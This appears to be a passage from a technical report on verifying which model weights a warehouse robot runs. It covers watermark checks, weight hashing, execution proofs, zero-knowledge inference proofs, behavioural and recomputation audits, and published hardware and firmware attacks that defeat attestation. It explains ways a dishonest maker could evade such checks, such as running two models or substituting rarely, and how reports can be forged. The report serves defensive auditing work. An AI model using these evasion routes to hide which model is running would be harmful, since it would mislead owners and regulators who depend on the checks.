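Zhang and colleagues tested six language models with 1 to 15 billion weights on an eight-core Arm processor. The checks accepted every watermarked model and rejected every model without a watermark. They made each token take 9.3% longer on average with 4-bit weights and 8.3% longer with 8-bit weights. Running the whole model in the protected environment would have increased the time per token by 473% and 626%, respectively.

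A partly altered model can escape if the program happens to pick only unaltered layers. If someone has altered *t* of *n* layers and each check covers *k*, the chance of escaping *r* checks is:

```
( C(n-t, k) / C(n, k) )^r
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* layers from *n*. For a model with 36 layers and 4 per check, the formula gives these results:

| Altered layers | Chance of escaping one check | Chance of escaping ten checks |
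|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 2 | 79% | 9% |
| 4 | 61% | 0.7% |
| All 36 | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues report that ten checks catch a change to four layers more than 99% of the time. Catching a change to a single layer with the same confidence would take about 40 checks, or 4,000 tokens. The formula also relies on an altered layer always failing its check. This held when the team retrained four layers of a model, but they didn't test whether changing a few of the model's bits would disturb the watermark. Such a small edit might leave all 20 watermark bits unchanged.

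AttestLLM is better suited to a maker worried about resellers than to a warehouse that wants to check the maker. It assumes the operating system is secure, so it doesn't protect against an intruder who has taken over Linux. A maker could also put a valid watermark in a cheaper model, because the watermark shows only that the maker approved the weights. Watermarking also changes the weights, so a laboratory would have to test the watermarked version. If every robot had its own watermark, a fleet of 200 would have 200 different model hashes, and no single test report would match them all.

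### Hashing once and protecting the memory

If nobody can alter the weights after they load, one hash is enough. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, do this for language models that answer questions about several parties' private data. Their system hashes the weights once at start-up, which took 58 to 65 seconds for three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. It includes that hash in the signed statement for each answer, along with hashes of the instructions, input and output.

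When the hash was reused, measuring the data and getting a signature from the hardware for each statement added 0.02% to 0.18% to the running time. The system can also create its own signing key inside the protected environment and have the hardware certify that key once, which reduced the added time to 0.014% or less. PAL\*M, by contrast, hashed all the weights again for a single answer.

The saving depends on the hardware. Duddu and He used an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU, both in modes that keep other software out of the model's memory. According to Lin and colleagues, Nvidia's protected mode also prevents their memory attack, because it gives the entire GPU to one customer. Duddu and He's guarantees do not cover side-channel attacks.

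A Jetson Thor apparently has no such mode for its GPU, so a hash taken at 6:00 wouldn't show whether the weights had changed by 14:00. The robot could hash its weights again at intervals. At the speed Duddu and He measured, hashing the warehouse robot's 6 GB would take a little over 20 seconds each time. The hashing program would have to run where an intruder in Linux couldn't reach it, and at unpredictable times. Otherwise the intruder could put the correct weights back just before each check.

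### Proving where one result came from

Hashing the weights, even repeatedly, doesn't show that the robot used them to choose its last movement. That requires a proof of execution, which VECODI (Kiri and colleagues, June 2026) produces on a small Arm controller, the kind of chip that runs a sensor or a simple appliance.

These controllers divide their memory into a secure part and an ordinary part. Putting the model and all its software in the secure part would protect them, but it would also put tens of thousands of lines of complicated code next to the device's keys. VECODI instead creates a third area in ordinary memory, which other ordinary software can't alter and which can't itself reach the secure part. A prediction works like this:

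1. The model's provider installs the program and the model, and the secure part stores their expected hash.
2. Before first use, the secure part checks the hash and locks the memory that holds the program and model.
3. An authorised user sends a signed request with a counter that goes up each time, so nobody can reuse an old request.
4. The secure part turns off interrupts, which are the signals that make a processor switch to another task. It then starts the program at its proper beginning.
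5. The program reads the sensor, runs the model and finishes.
6. The secure part locks the memory again and signs the program's identity, the model's identity, the counter, the settings and the result.

The same program reads the sensor and runs the model, so ordinary software can't swap the image in between. The person checking the proof doesn't need to see the image, which helps protect the privacy of anyone the camera films.

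Kiri and colleagues ran VECODI on a board with 256 KB of working memory and an image model of about 76 KB. A prediction took 1,161.76 milliseconds, only 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) longer than without the protection. They left the signature, which takes another 230 milliseconds, out of the comparison because any design that signs its results has the same delay.

VECODI's secure part needed 1,523 lines of code. A version that put everything in the secure part needed 34,865, so VECODI's trusted computing base was 95.64% smaller. The larger version didn't fit on the board, because the secure part has 64 KB of working memory, so the team timed VECODI against the same program in ordinary memory.

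VECODI was tested against one example of each attack it was designed to stop, including reading protected memory, repeating an old request and forging the model's identity, and it blocked them all. Its guarantees don't cover physical attacks.

VECODI is far from ready to run the warehouse robot. The robot's weights take up more than 75,000 times as much space as the test model, and the robot makes 25 predictions a second, while the board needs over a second for one. With interrupts off, the chip can't respond to anything else during a prediction, which would be dangerous on a controller that has to stop a motor. A more realistic use is a separate sensor with one slow job, such as confirming that a shelf is empty.

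### Splitting a model between two kinds of memory

Designs that put only some of a model's layers in protected memory are usually meant to keep the model secret. A thief who copies the exposed layers still lacks the others, so the copy is of little use.

This doesn't help the warehouse much. The warehouse needs to know that nobody has altered the model, and an intruder can still change the exposed layers. Kiri and colleagues compared four earlier designs for Arm devices, three of which split the model or hide parts of it, and judged that none could prove a result authentic. Splitting can also slow the device down, since the processor has to switch between the two parts during each prediction.

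VECODI can also use a split. In the experiment, the last three layers were encrypted in storage and the others were readable, but the hash check and the memory lock cover both groups. An intruder can therefore read the unencrypted layers but can't change them unnoticed. A buyer who hears that a model is "partly protected" should ask whether an intruder can only read the remaining layers or can also change them.

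### Mathematical proofs

A cryptographic proof of inference can show that particular weights produced a particular output without relying on protected hardware. The computer that runs the model first publishes a hash that fixes the weights. It then expresses the calculation as equations, combines them into polynomials, and proves that they all hold. The person checking tests the polynomials at random points instead of repeating the calculation. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a false calculation would almost certainly fail the test.

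*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses one workstation GPU to prove runs of language models with around 30 billion weights. For a model with 32 billion weights and a 4,096-token sequence, the proof took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents. Across the tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The 4,096-token proof is about 135 MiB, and one ordinary processor core can check it in 19 seconds without the weights.

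The equations need exact whole numbers, but AI models normally use rounded fractions, so Solberg replaces the model with a whole-number version. This version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. For a robot maker, it would be another converted model with its own hash and safety tests.

To save time, Sable calculates with whole numbers modulo a prime just above 2.1 billion, so numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Without a safeguard, a dishonest prover could pass off a sum that exceeds the prime by 5 as a sum of 5. Sable prevents this by proving limits on the size of the numbers at every step.

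Sable suits models with published weights, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a secret model. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100 for a model that uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. By default, though, each proof checks only one output token.

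Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, avoids the whole-number version by checking a random sample of the original calculation and allowing for rounding. If a fraction *s* of the work is wrong and the proof samples *k* pieces, the chance of catching it is:

```
1 - (1 - s)^k
```

With the default settings, the proof samples 105 pieces from each of three groups. A provider that skipped half the work would have about one chance in 2^105 of escaping detection, and its chance would still be tiny after a vast number of retries. But a provider that skips slightly less than half stays within the permitted limit. Lowering the limit to 10% requires 2,073 samples and makes proving take 6.6 times as much computation. In one test with the default limit, proving one response from a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU.

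None of these systems can prove predictions as fast as a robot makes them. If Sable's ratio held for the converted GR00T model, each 40-millisecond prediction would take up to two seconds to prove, and the 720,000 predictions in an eight-hour shift would take over 300 hours. A maker could instead prove 300 randomly chosen predictions overnight, in about ten minutes. But the proof would start from the recorded image, so it couldn't show that the image came from the robot's camera.

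### When the hardware can't report

Many robots already in use have no TPM, no working measured boot and no protected environment that the owner can use. The owner can still compare the robot's behaviour with that of the approved model. Most research on such comparisons concerns language models sold over the internet, whose customers also have to judge the model by its behaviour.

A customer can send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets of answers could have come from one source. In *Model Equality Testing*, first released in 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin measure the distance between the two sets like this:

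```
distance^2 = average similarity within set A
           + average similarity within set B
           - 2 x average similarity between A and B
```

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set, and the distance should be close to zero. To judge whether a distance is too large to be due to chance, the tester can pool the answers, split them randomly into two sets many times, and count how often the distance is at least as large.

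With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across alterations including quantization and fine-tuning. In the summer of 2024, it found that 11 of 31 commercial services running Llama models gave answers that didn't match Meta's published weights. A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, since a provider may have quantized the model or changed a setting without thinking it important.

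Such tests become much weaker if a provider substitutes the model only some of the time. If one answer in ten comes from a cheaper model, the difference between the two sets is only a tenth as large, and the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 study by Cai and colleagues, also found that text-only tests work poorly against quantized models and random switching. Song concludes that customers can't detect rare substitutions from the visible text alone.

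### Testing a robot by watching it

A robot is harder to test this way because it never sees exactly the same image twice and each attempt takes time, whereas a customer can send a language model the same prompt a thousand times in a few minutes. The owner may also see only whether the robot picked up a box, which is far less information than a paragraph of text.

The number of attempts needed depends on how different the two models are. The table assumes that the approved model succeeds 95% of the time. It uses the standard formula for comparing two success rates, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the substitute.

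| Substitute's success rate | Attempts needed with each model |
|---|---|
| 75% | About 50 |
| 90% | About 430 |
| 94% | About 8,100 |

At one attempt a minute, the second row takes about seven hours per model and the third more than five days of continuous testing. The test conditions would also have to stay the same throughout, because a change in lighting could affect the success rate more than a change of model.

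Small tests can easily mislead. In the robot-arm experiment by Gao and colleagues, the unaltered model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, and a version with 100 random bits changed succeeded in 16 of 20. The changes almost certainly didn't improve the robot. With 20 attempts, 14 successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Even after no successes in 30 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 11.6%.

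False alarms add up across a fleet too. If a warehouse tested 200 unaltered robots every week with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would get about ten false alarms a week. It could use a stricter threshold, but then each test would need more attempts to detect a substituted model.

The owner would learn more by feeding recorded images straight into the robot's software and reading the movements it calculates. This removes the camera noise and allows thousands of tests an hour. But it requires a test connection from the maker, and a dishonest maker could have the robot use the approved model whenever that connection is in use.

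### Recomputing what the robot did

Recomputation avoids that problem by using records of ordinary work. The robot logs its inputs and outputs. An auditor then runs some of those inputs through a model with the approved weights and compares the results with the logged outputs.

Checking a language model can take far less data than comparing two sets of answers. *DiFR*, a 2025 method, reruns the model with the same random seed (the number that determines its random choices) and compares the tokens. Within 300 tokens, it distinguished 4-bit versions from the original with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A variant that also records a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values needed only two tokens. *TOPLOC*, also from 2025, stores 258 bytes of fingerprint for every 32 tokens and reports no false alarms or missed changes in its tests.

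Song points out that these methods need the weights, the full input and the random seed, which customers of a closed service don't have. The warehouse is better placed because it owns the robot and can keep the camera images, and a laboratory that tested the model may already have the weights under a confidentiality agreement. Sensor noise doesn't matter here because the auditor uses the exact image the robot recorded.

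For each prediction, the log has to include the unaltered image, the instruction, the positions of the robot's joints and any random numbers the model used. Models like π0 start each movement from random noise, so without a record of that noise the auditor would calculate a different but equally valid movement. The image has to be unaltered because ordinary video compression would change the model's input.

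Storing everything would take a lot of space, but a random sample is often enough. If a substitute makes 1% of the predictions, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it makes 0.1%, the auditor needs to check about 3,000. A small uncompressed colour image is roughly 150 KB, so 300 images take up only about 45 MB. These samples give a 95% chance of detection only if the auditor can recognise every substituted prediction.

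That may be difficult, because a robot's movements are continuous numbers and the auditor has to allow for rounding. Gao and colleagues found that converting one model's weights to 8 bits changed its movements by about 0.003, when a typical movement measured 0.8. An attack that changed three chosen bits shifted them by 0.83. An auditor who accepted differences of up to 0.01 would easily catch the attack but would miss the conversion, even though some conversions make robots less reliable. The auditor could set a much tighter limit by using the same engine file, software and type of chip as the robot.

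The auditor should also choose the sample after the robot has finished its work. If the robot's software has access to the sample in advance, it can use the approved model for those predictions and another for the rest. Choosing late requires the robot to keep all its records until then, or at least to send a hash of each one to the warehouse's server as it works, so that nobody can rewrite them afterwards.

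A dishonest maker could still have the robot run both models at once, logging the approved model's movements but carrying out the other's. Song's proofs have the same limitation, because they show that the provider has a correct calculation but not which machine ran it or when. Running both models would cost a cloud company more than being honest, but a robot maker trying to hide an unapproved model might accept the extra cost. To catch this, the warehouse would have to compare the robot's logged movements with its actual ones, using a separate camera or position sensors that the main computer can't control.

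## How these protections have been broken

Researchers have broken nearly every layer described so far, from the Bluetooth link that connects a new robot to Wi-Fi down to the keys that sign attestation reports. For the warehouse, what matters most about each attack is how close the attacker had to get and whether the attack would have changed robot 12's report.

### Taking control over Bluetooth

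In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth feature that owners use to connect Unitree robots to Wi-Fi. The flaw let anyone in Bluetooth range take full control of the robot's computer. It affected two four-legged robots, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The robots encrypted the set-up messages, but the keys were built into the firmware, and Makris had published them in July. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, says in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) that all four models were affected because they share firmware, and rates the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10.

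Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May and went public after the company stopped answering. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published another way to take over the G1 by Bluetooth, again without pairing or a password. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that part of the weakness was in Unitree's cloud service, which would unlock a robot's secret key for any logged-in customer without checking that the customer owned that robot. The rest was in the robot's firmware, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists the G1 EDU, the version for research and teaching, as affected up to firmware 1.5.2. Laflamme found a separate way for someone on the robot's wired network to take full control.

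This second set of flaws is largely fixed. Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service before Laflamme published. The firmware fix took longer. In August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) still described the fixed version as unverified. Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). It reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme hasn't tested it himself.

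In both years, the researchers warned that a hacked robot could attack the next one in range. Laflamme tried this with only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far such an attack would spread through a fleet.

Laflamme lists swapping or backdooring the G1's onboard image-recognition models among the things an intruder could do, along with turning off collision detection. To see how much of this attestation would catch, suppose the warehouse robot had a similar flaw, but also had a TPM, measured boot and a read-only model package:

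| What the intruder does | What the start-up report shows | What could expose the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Steers the robot, or turns off a safety check until the next restart | Nothing unusual | An outside camera, or safety hardware the main computer can't control |
| Overwrites weights in the model package | Nothing unusual | dm-verity, which blocks the altered data when the robot next reads it |
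| Makes the robot load another model from elsewhere on the disk | Nothing unusual, unless the measured settings fix which model to load | File measurement by Linux, or recomputing logged predictions |
| Hides a program among the files that run after start-up | Nothing unusual, unless the measurement covers those files | Measuring the whole system image |
| Replaces the bootloader | A new hash, if secure boot lets the robot start at all | The warehouse's list of reference values |

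Makris warned of an attack that fits the fourth row, in which an attacker could hide a program in the robot's start-up routine that sends out data and prevents the owner from installing new firmware. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the Go2 that would allow a similar lasting change. Someone on the same network could store a program on the robot and tie it to a button on the handheld controller. The program would then run with full privileges whenever somebody pressed the button, even after a restart. If a robot measures only its firmware and kernel, its registers would hold the same values before and after such a change.

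Unitree's encryption of its firmware updates was also flawed. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), it left the necessary key material within an attacker's reach, so someone could alter an update and the robot would still trust it. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026, although no one had publicly documented a way to get an altered update onto a robot by then. Signed updates would avoid the problem because the robot wouldn't hold the secret key. Measured boot would also record the altered firmware under an unfamiliar hash, as long as the program doing the measuring was unaltered.

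### When nobody alters the robot

An attacker may be able to control a robot without changing anything on it. On the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces use, anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, then watch its cameras, steer it or trigger its emergency stop. Three Spanish researchers found this flaw and two related ones, and INCIBE's advisory on them reports no fix.

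Each Shark robot vacuum had a certificate for connecting to Amazon's cloud, but the certificate's permissions were too broad. A researcher known as tokay0 showed that someone could use a certificate taken from one vacuum to send commands to another. SharkNinja fixed this in its cloud service in July 2026, so owners didn't have to install anything.

All of these machines would have correctly passed attestation, because they were running their makers' software, but that software was accepting commands from the wrong person. The warehouse therefore needs both a passed attestation check on robot 12 and a separate check on who can send it commands.

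### Counting the known flaws

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database on 2 December 2026 that collects known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they depend on. VicOne, the security company that staged the flyer demonstration with a robot dog, helped build it. VicOne researchers also organise the related Robotic Hacking Village, according to the village's description on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions. As a security company, VicOne stands to gain commercially if the problem looks serious.

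As Modern Robotics & A.I. reports, the group's first analysis uses data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Flaws that required touching the hardware | 8 of 1,134 | 0.7% |
| Robot-specific flaws exploitable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
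| Robot-specific flaws with a confirmed fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot-specific flaws that could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

For AI software, 90% of flaws had a confirmed fix. Part of the gap may come from record-keeping, because a maker can fix a flaw without telling anyone, and an update like Unitree's 1.5.5.0 can stay unconfirmed for months. Even so, a warehouse shouldn't assume that a published flaw in its robots has a fix.

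The figure of 8 probably understates the danger from people who can open the robot, because the database counts only flaws that someone has found and published. Looking for a missing password is much easier than disturbing a chip's power supply at the right moment, and researchers who do the latter often report it as a result about a chip, not a robot. The count is still a fair guide to where to start. In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree owners to put their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth, which costs far less than any of the hardware in the earlier sections.

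### Disturbing the power supply

In voltage glitching, an attacker lowers a processor's voltage for an instant, which can make it skip an instruction or misread a value. A well-timed dip can make the processor behave as if a security check had passed. The attacker needs the computer on a workbench, with wires attached to its power supply.

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), a study from the Technical University of Berlin, demonstrated a voltage glitching attack on Nvidia's Tegra X2. This is the chip in the Jetson TX2, an older relative of the warehouse robot's Thor, and Tesla and Mercedes-Benz also used it. The researchers found a hidden bootloader that Nvidia uses for testing and disables with fuses in finished products. After re-enabling it with a glitch, they could run their own code with the highest privileges and read out the keys that decrypt later start-up software.

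The burned fuses hadn't changed, but the chip had briefly failed to act on them. Even a permanent setting therefore protects a robot only if the processor reads it correctly. Nvidia can't repair chips it has already sold, because the first code they run is part of the silicon. The Berlin team pointed out that an attacker could leave a small device inside the machine to repeat the glitch during normal operation.

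Someone who runs code before the first measurement can choose which hashes to record, including those of the approved software, so a measured boot report wouldn't reliably reveal the attack.

In December 2023, university researchers Christian Werling, Niclas Kühnapfel and Hans Niklas Jacob presented a voltage attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer. They gained full control of it and extracted code, user data and cryptographic keys, including the unique key that the computer uses to prove its identity to Tesla's servers. Anyone with such a key can use another machine to answer an attestation challenge, and the verifier will receive a signature that is valid for the original car. A software update can add checks, but it can't stop the chip from reacting to a drop in voltage.

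The Berlin team argued that Tesla's protections also keep outsiders from camera recordings and sensor data that could help explain a crash. This report's warehouse owner might want access for the same reason, but hardware that protects the model from tampering can also keep investigators from examining it.

### Attacks on TPMs and small controllers

Neither attack carries over directly to Jetson Orin or Thor, which have different start-up code. But other researchers have applied the same idea to parts the warehouse robot relies on.

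In *faulTPM* (2023), Jacob, Werling and colleagues broke the firmware TPM in AMD's processors, which runs inside a protected part of the chip much as Nvidia's runs inside OP-TEE. After a few hours of physical access to the computer, they had the TPM's complete internal state, including every secret it protected. Someone with that state could copy the TPM's signing keys to a laptop and produce reports there. The attack shows that a firmware TPM is only as secure as the processor it runs on, but AMD's chips differ from Nvidia's, so it doesn't prove that Thor's firmware TPM would be broken the same way.

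A separate TPM chip can be attacked through the wires that connect it to the computer. Jeremy Boone's *TPM Genie* (2018) is a small device that sits on those wires and changes the messages passing through. It can replace the hash of an altered program with the hash of the approved one before it reaches the chip, so the TPM signs a false record.

The small Arm controllers that run motors and sensors are vulnerable too. In *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!* (2023), Marvin Saß, Richard Mitev and Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi tested four of them, all with the split between secure and ordinary memory that VECODI uses. Two had countermeasures against glitching, but these are generally designed to stop a single fault, so the team built equipment that produces several in a coordinated sequence. It took about a day on average to produce four consecutive faults.

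An attack like this yields the secrets of one robot, so an attacker has to repeat it for each robot if the maker has given every one its own keys. If the whole fleet shares a key, as Unitree's robots did for Bluetooth set-up, attacking one robot gives the attacker the key to all of them.

### Forged reports from genuine servers

Protected server hardware matters to the warehouse when part of the robot's model runs in the cloud, or when a laboratory or maker tests the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and publishes a signed score. In the autumn of 2025, three groups of researchers broke this hardware's protections with interposers, small circuit boards that fit between a memory module and its socket.

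| Attack | Who found it | Memory type and cost | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | DDR4, under $1,000 | Recovered the key that an Intel server uses to sign attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | DDR4, about $50 | Read and changed protected memory on Intel servers, and let an altered virtual machine pass attestation on AMD servers |
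| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix | DDR5, under $1,000 | Recovered signing keys on newer servers and used them to forge reports |

The processor encrypts everything it sends to memory, so an interposer captures only scrambled data. But these servers always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can recognise when a value repeats and, by comparing many repeats, work out some of the values. WireTap and TEE.fail used this to recover signing keys from the server's own attestation software.

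Battering RAM depends on a second gap, which is that the processor cannot tell whether the encrypted data it reads back is current or an old copy. Intel's earlier and much smaller protected memory checked this with a hash tree, similar to the one dm-verity uses for a disk. Updating such a tree for all of a server's memory would slow the server down, and Intel left it out when it extended the protection to hundreds of gigabytes.

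A forged report made with a genuine key has a valid signature and whatever hashes the forger chose, so a verifier can't tell it from a real one. If the verifier accepts any genuine Intel chip, the forger can use a key taken from a server they bought, without access to the server the customer thinks it is using. A verifier can reduce this risk by accepting only machines on an approved list, much as the warehouse's service keeps a separate key on file for each robot.

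TEE.fail also weakens the evidence that test scores are genuine. The team showed that forged processor reports could undermine Nvidia's protected mode for GPUs, so a customer could receive evidence that AI work was protected when it was not. *PAL\*M* relies on that combination of Intel processor and Nvidia GPU to sign test scores. A dishonest maker that ran the test on its own server would need to buy only an interposer to sign a fabricated score.

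More attacks followed in 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (September 2026) describes DDRop, which puts old encrypted data back into the memory of Intel and AMD servers. The attacker needs both an interposer and control of the server. Mior and Skyfall, which appeared in November, expose data in AMD's protected virtual machines to a dishonest cloud company. Mior also lets the attacker change memory and forge attestation reports, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

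### If the owner is the attacker

After the 2025 attacks, Intel and AMD said these products are not designed to stop physical attacks, and AMD said it had no plans to counter them. Both companies do publish fixes for other flaws. In November 2026, they disclosed more than 200 flaws, including critical ones in the software for TDX, Intel's technology for protected virtual machines. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that some fixes were still pending or unavailable.

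Excluding physical attacks makes much less sense for a robot than for a data centre, where guards and cameras keep most people away from the servers. A robot may spend ten years in a building where its owner has the keys, a workshop and plenty of time.

Whether this matters depends on who is checking whom. If the warehouse's owner wants to know which model the maker installed, the owner has no reason to attack the robot. The risk then comes from other people who have handled it, such as the maker's staff or a service technician. If a regulator, an insurer or a leasing company wants evidence about the owner, the party being checked has physical access to the robot. An owner who has found a faster but unapproved model might think an attack is worth a $1,000 tool and a week's work. In that case, a valid report shows either that the robot runs the approved model or that somebody has attacked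 its hardware, and the regulator has to judge which is more likely.

This attack is harder on a robot's computer such as Thor than on a server. The interposers from 2025 fit between a plug-in memory module and its socket, but Thor's memory chips are soldered in place. A skilled technician can still reach the connections. Thor's GPU also seems to have no protected mode, so an owner who controls Linux could change the running model without any special equipment.

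Physical attacks leave traces that an inspector can look for, such as a broken seal, extra wires or a gap in the robot's record of regular reports. A regulator that can't trust the owner could therefore combine attestation with unannounced visits, during which inspectors hash the robot's storage on the regulator's own computer.

### An 18-year-old flaw in start-up firmware

The firmware that starts a computer can itself have flaws. Most manufacturers base their UEFI firmware on EDK II, a shared open-source project, and Nvidia does the same for Jetson computers. In 2026, AI models at Google and Anthropic separately found a serious flaw in the EDK II code that loads an operating system over a network. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) traces the mistake to April 2008. Google's team found it in May with a review system built on its Gemini models,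 and an unreleased Anthropic model found it in early September from the source code alone.

An attacker needs no password but has to reach the machine over the network during the short time it is starting that way. Crashing the machine is easy, but running code on it also requires knowing exactly which firmware it has. Google's team did this in a laboratory and then started an unsigned operating system while Secure Boot was still on. TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, published a warning on 22 October and rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10.

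A fix exists, but each hardware maker has to add it to its own firmware and release the update. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that this could take months. The affected code has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023.

On the warehouse robot, the attestation report would correctly show a genuine version of UEFI in register 0 and Secure Boot as enabled. But UEFI supplies the later measurements, so an attacker who has taken it over could send the TPM the hashes of the approved operating system and start a different one. If the attacker left the measuring code alone, the unsigned system would appear in the later registers and the attack would be detected.

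Robots usually start from their own disks, so the flaw is most dangerous to a robot whose firmware tries the network when the disk fails. A maker can turn off this network fallback. The warehouse can also use attestation to find robots that still need the fix, because register 0 identifies the firmware version. Once the whole fleet has the fix, the warehouse should remove the old hash from its approved list. The maker should also raise the minimum firmware version in the fuses, so that nobody can bring the flaw back by reinstalling the old firmware.

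### A flaw in a root of trust

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers mistakes that make a program do the wrong thing without crashing. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists Caliptra among the affected projects. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust for the chips in data-centre servers, and it measures the first software that a chip runs.

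Caliptra's developers have since patched the flaw in the published design, but the patch doesn't repair existing chips. Some of Caliptra's code is fixed in the silicon, and manufacturers can correct mistakes in that code only by making new chips.

NCC Group (2023), a security company, had assessed Caliptra for Microsoft in August and September 2023. The flaw's later discovery shows that an old audit isn't enough to justify relying on a root of trust for the life of a robot. The reviewers didn't necessarily miss the flaw, since the developers may have written the affected code after the review.

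An attestation report cannot be relied on to reveal a flaw in the component that produces it. The verifier learns of the flaw from a public warning and can then use the reported version numbers to find the affected machines. The list of reference values should therefore be reviewed regularly, even when none of the robots has changed.

Anthropic's researchers also found more than a hundred bugs in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel. Linux developers are patching them. Such a bug can sometimes let an ordinary program take over the kernel after start-up, which would undermine dm-verity and IMA.

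AI models are getting better at finding such flaws. Without any hints, Anthropic gave several models the source code of programs that contained 21 known mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Defenders can use these models before attackers do, as happened with EDK II. But a robot benefits only when its maker sends out an update, and the count of robot flaws suggests that makers often don't.

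### Signing keys that have to last for years

All of these attacks bypassed the cryptography. Unitree's messages were encrypted, but the keys were easy to find. The interposers exploited how servers use encryption, not a flaw in the cipher.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, described no immediate threat to the public, and brought forward their own move to newer standards to the first half of 2027. The US National Security Agency had already spoken of a "significant threat" to encryption systems. According to *AI models found flaws in internet cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed* (Zorz, 2026), the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum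 computers.

A robot's maker can't yet tell whether the algorithms it uses are among the weak ones. A website can change algorithms with a software update, but some of a robot's keys are in its hardware. If a signature algorithm failed, an attacker could sign files in the maker's name without stealing its key, and the maker's options would depend on which key was affected:

| Key | Where it is | What the maker could do |
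|---|---|---|
| Boot-signing keys | A combined hash in the fuses, checked by code in the chip | Revoke the weak keys and sign with another type, if the fuses already include one |
| UEFI Secure Boot keys | Storage that authorised updates can change | Send out new keys, if the firmware supports a newer algorithm |
| TPM endorsement key | Inside the TPM | Replace the TPM, or issue a new key if the TPM supports a newer algorithm |
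| Model-signing key | The maker's own systems | Sign the models again with a newer algorithm |

The boot-signing keys are the most serious problem, because an attacker who could forge the maker's signature could install a bootloader that passes secure boot and then records false hashes.

Nvidia gives an example of 16 boot keys, four of which use XMSS, a signature scheme based on a hash function. A weakness in the mathematics behind RSA or elliptic curves wouldn't break XMSS. But the chip accepts software signed with any of the 16 keys, so the four XMSS keys add no protection until the maker revokes the other twelve. Since the maker can revoke only the first 15 keys, the sixteenth should use XMSS, and the maker has to decide this before burning the fuses.

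The endorsement key is a smaller problem, but still expensive for a large fleet. Infineon's current TPM for Thor lacks the new standard signature algorithm, so a warehouse that expects to keep its robots for ten years could ask for a TPM that a technician can replace.

A robot accepts new keys when it receives an instruction signed with the old ones. Once other people can forge the old signatures, they can send such instructions too, so the maker has to switch the fleet to a new algorithm before the old one is broken. A robot that was offline during the switch may need a visit from a technician.

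Old records would also lose some of their value as evidence. Suppose robot 12 injures someone in 2027 and a court examines the case in 2034. If the signature algorithm has been broken by then, a signed report dated 2027 proves little, because anyone could have forged it shortly before the trial. A hash of the report published in a public log in 2027 would still show that the report existed then, as long as the hash function is sound and independent parties have kept copies of the log.

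## What standards and laws require

None of the main laws and standards for robots, vehicles and medical devices requires a machine to prove to an outsider which weights it is running. A warehouse owner who wants that proof would have to get it by contract. Several rules do require a machine to identify its safety software, protect it from tampering or log changes to it, and some of them could cover a model's weights.

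Suppose the warehouse is in Germany and has ordered a second batch of robots for delivery in February 2027.

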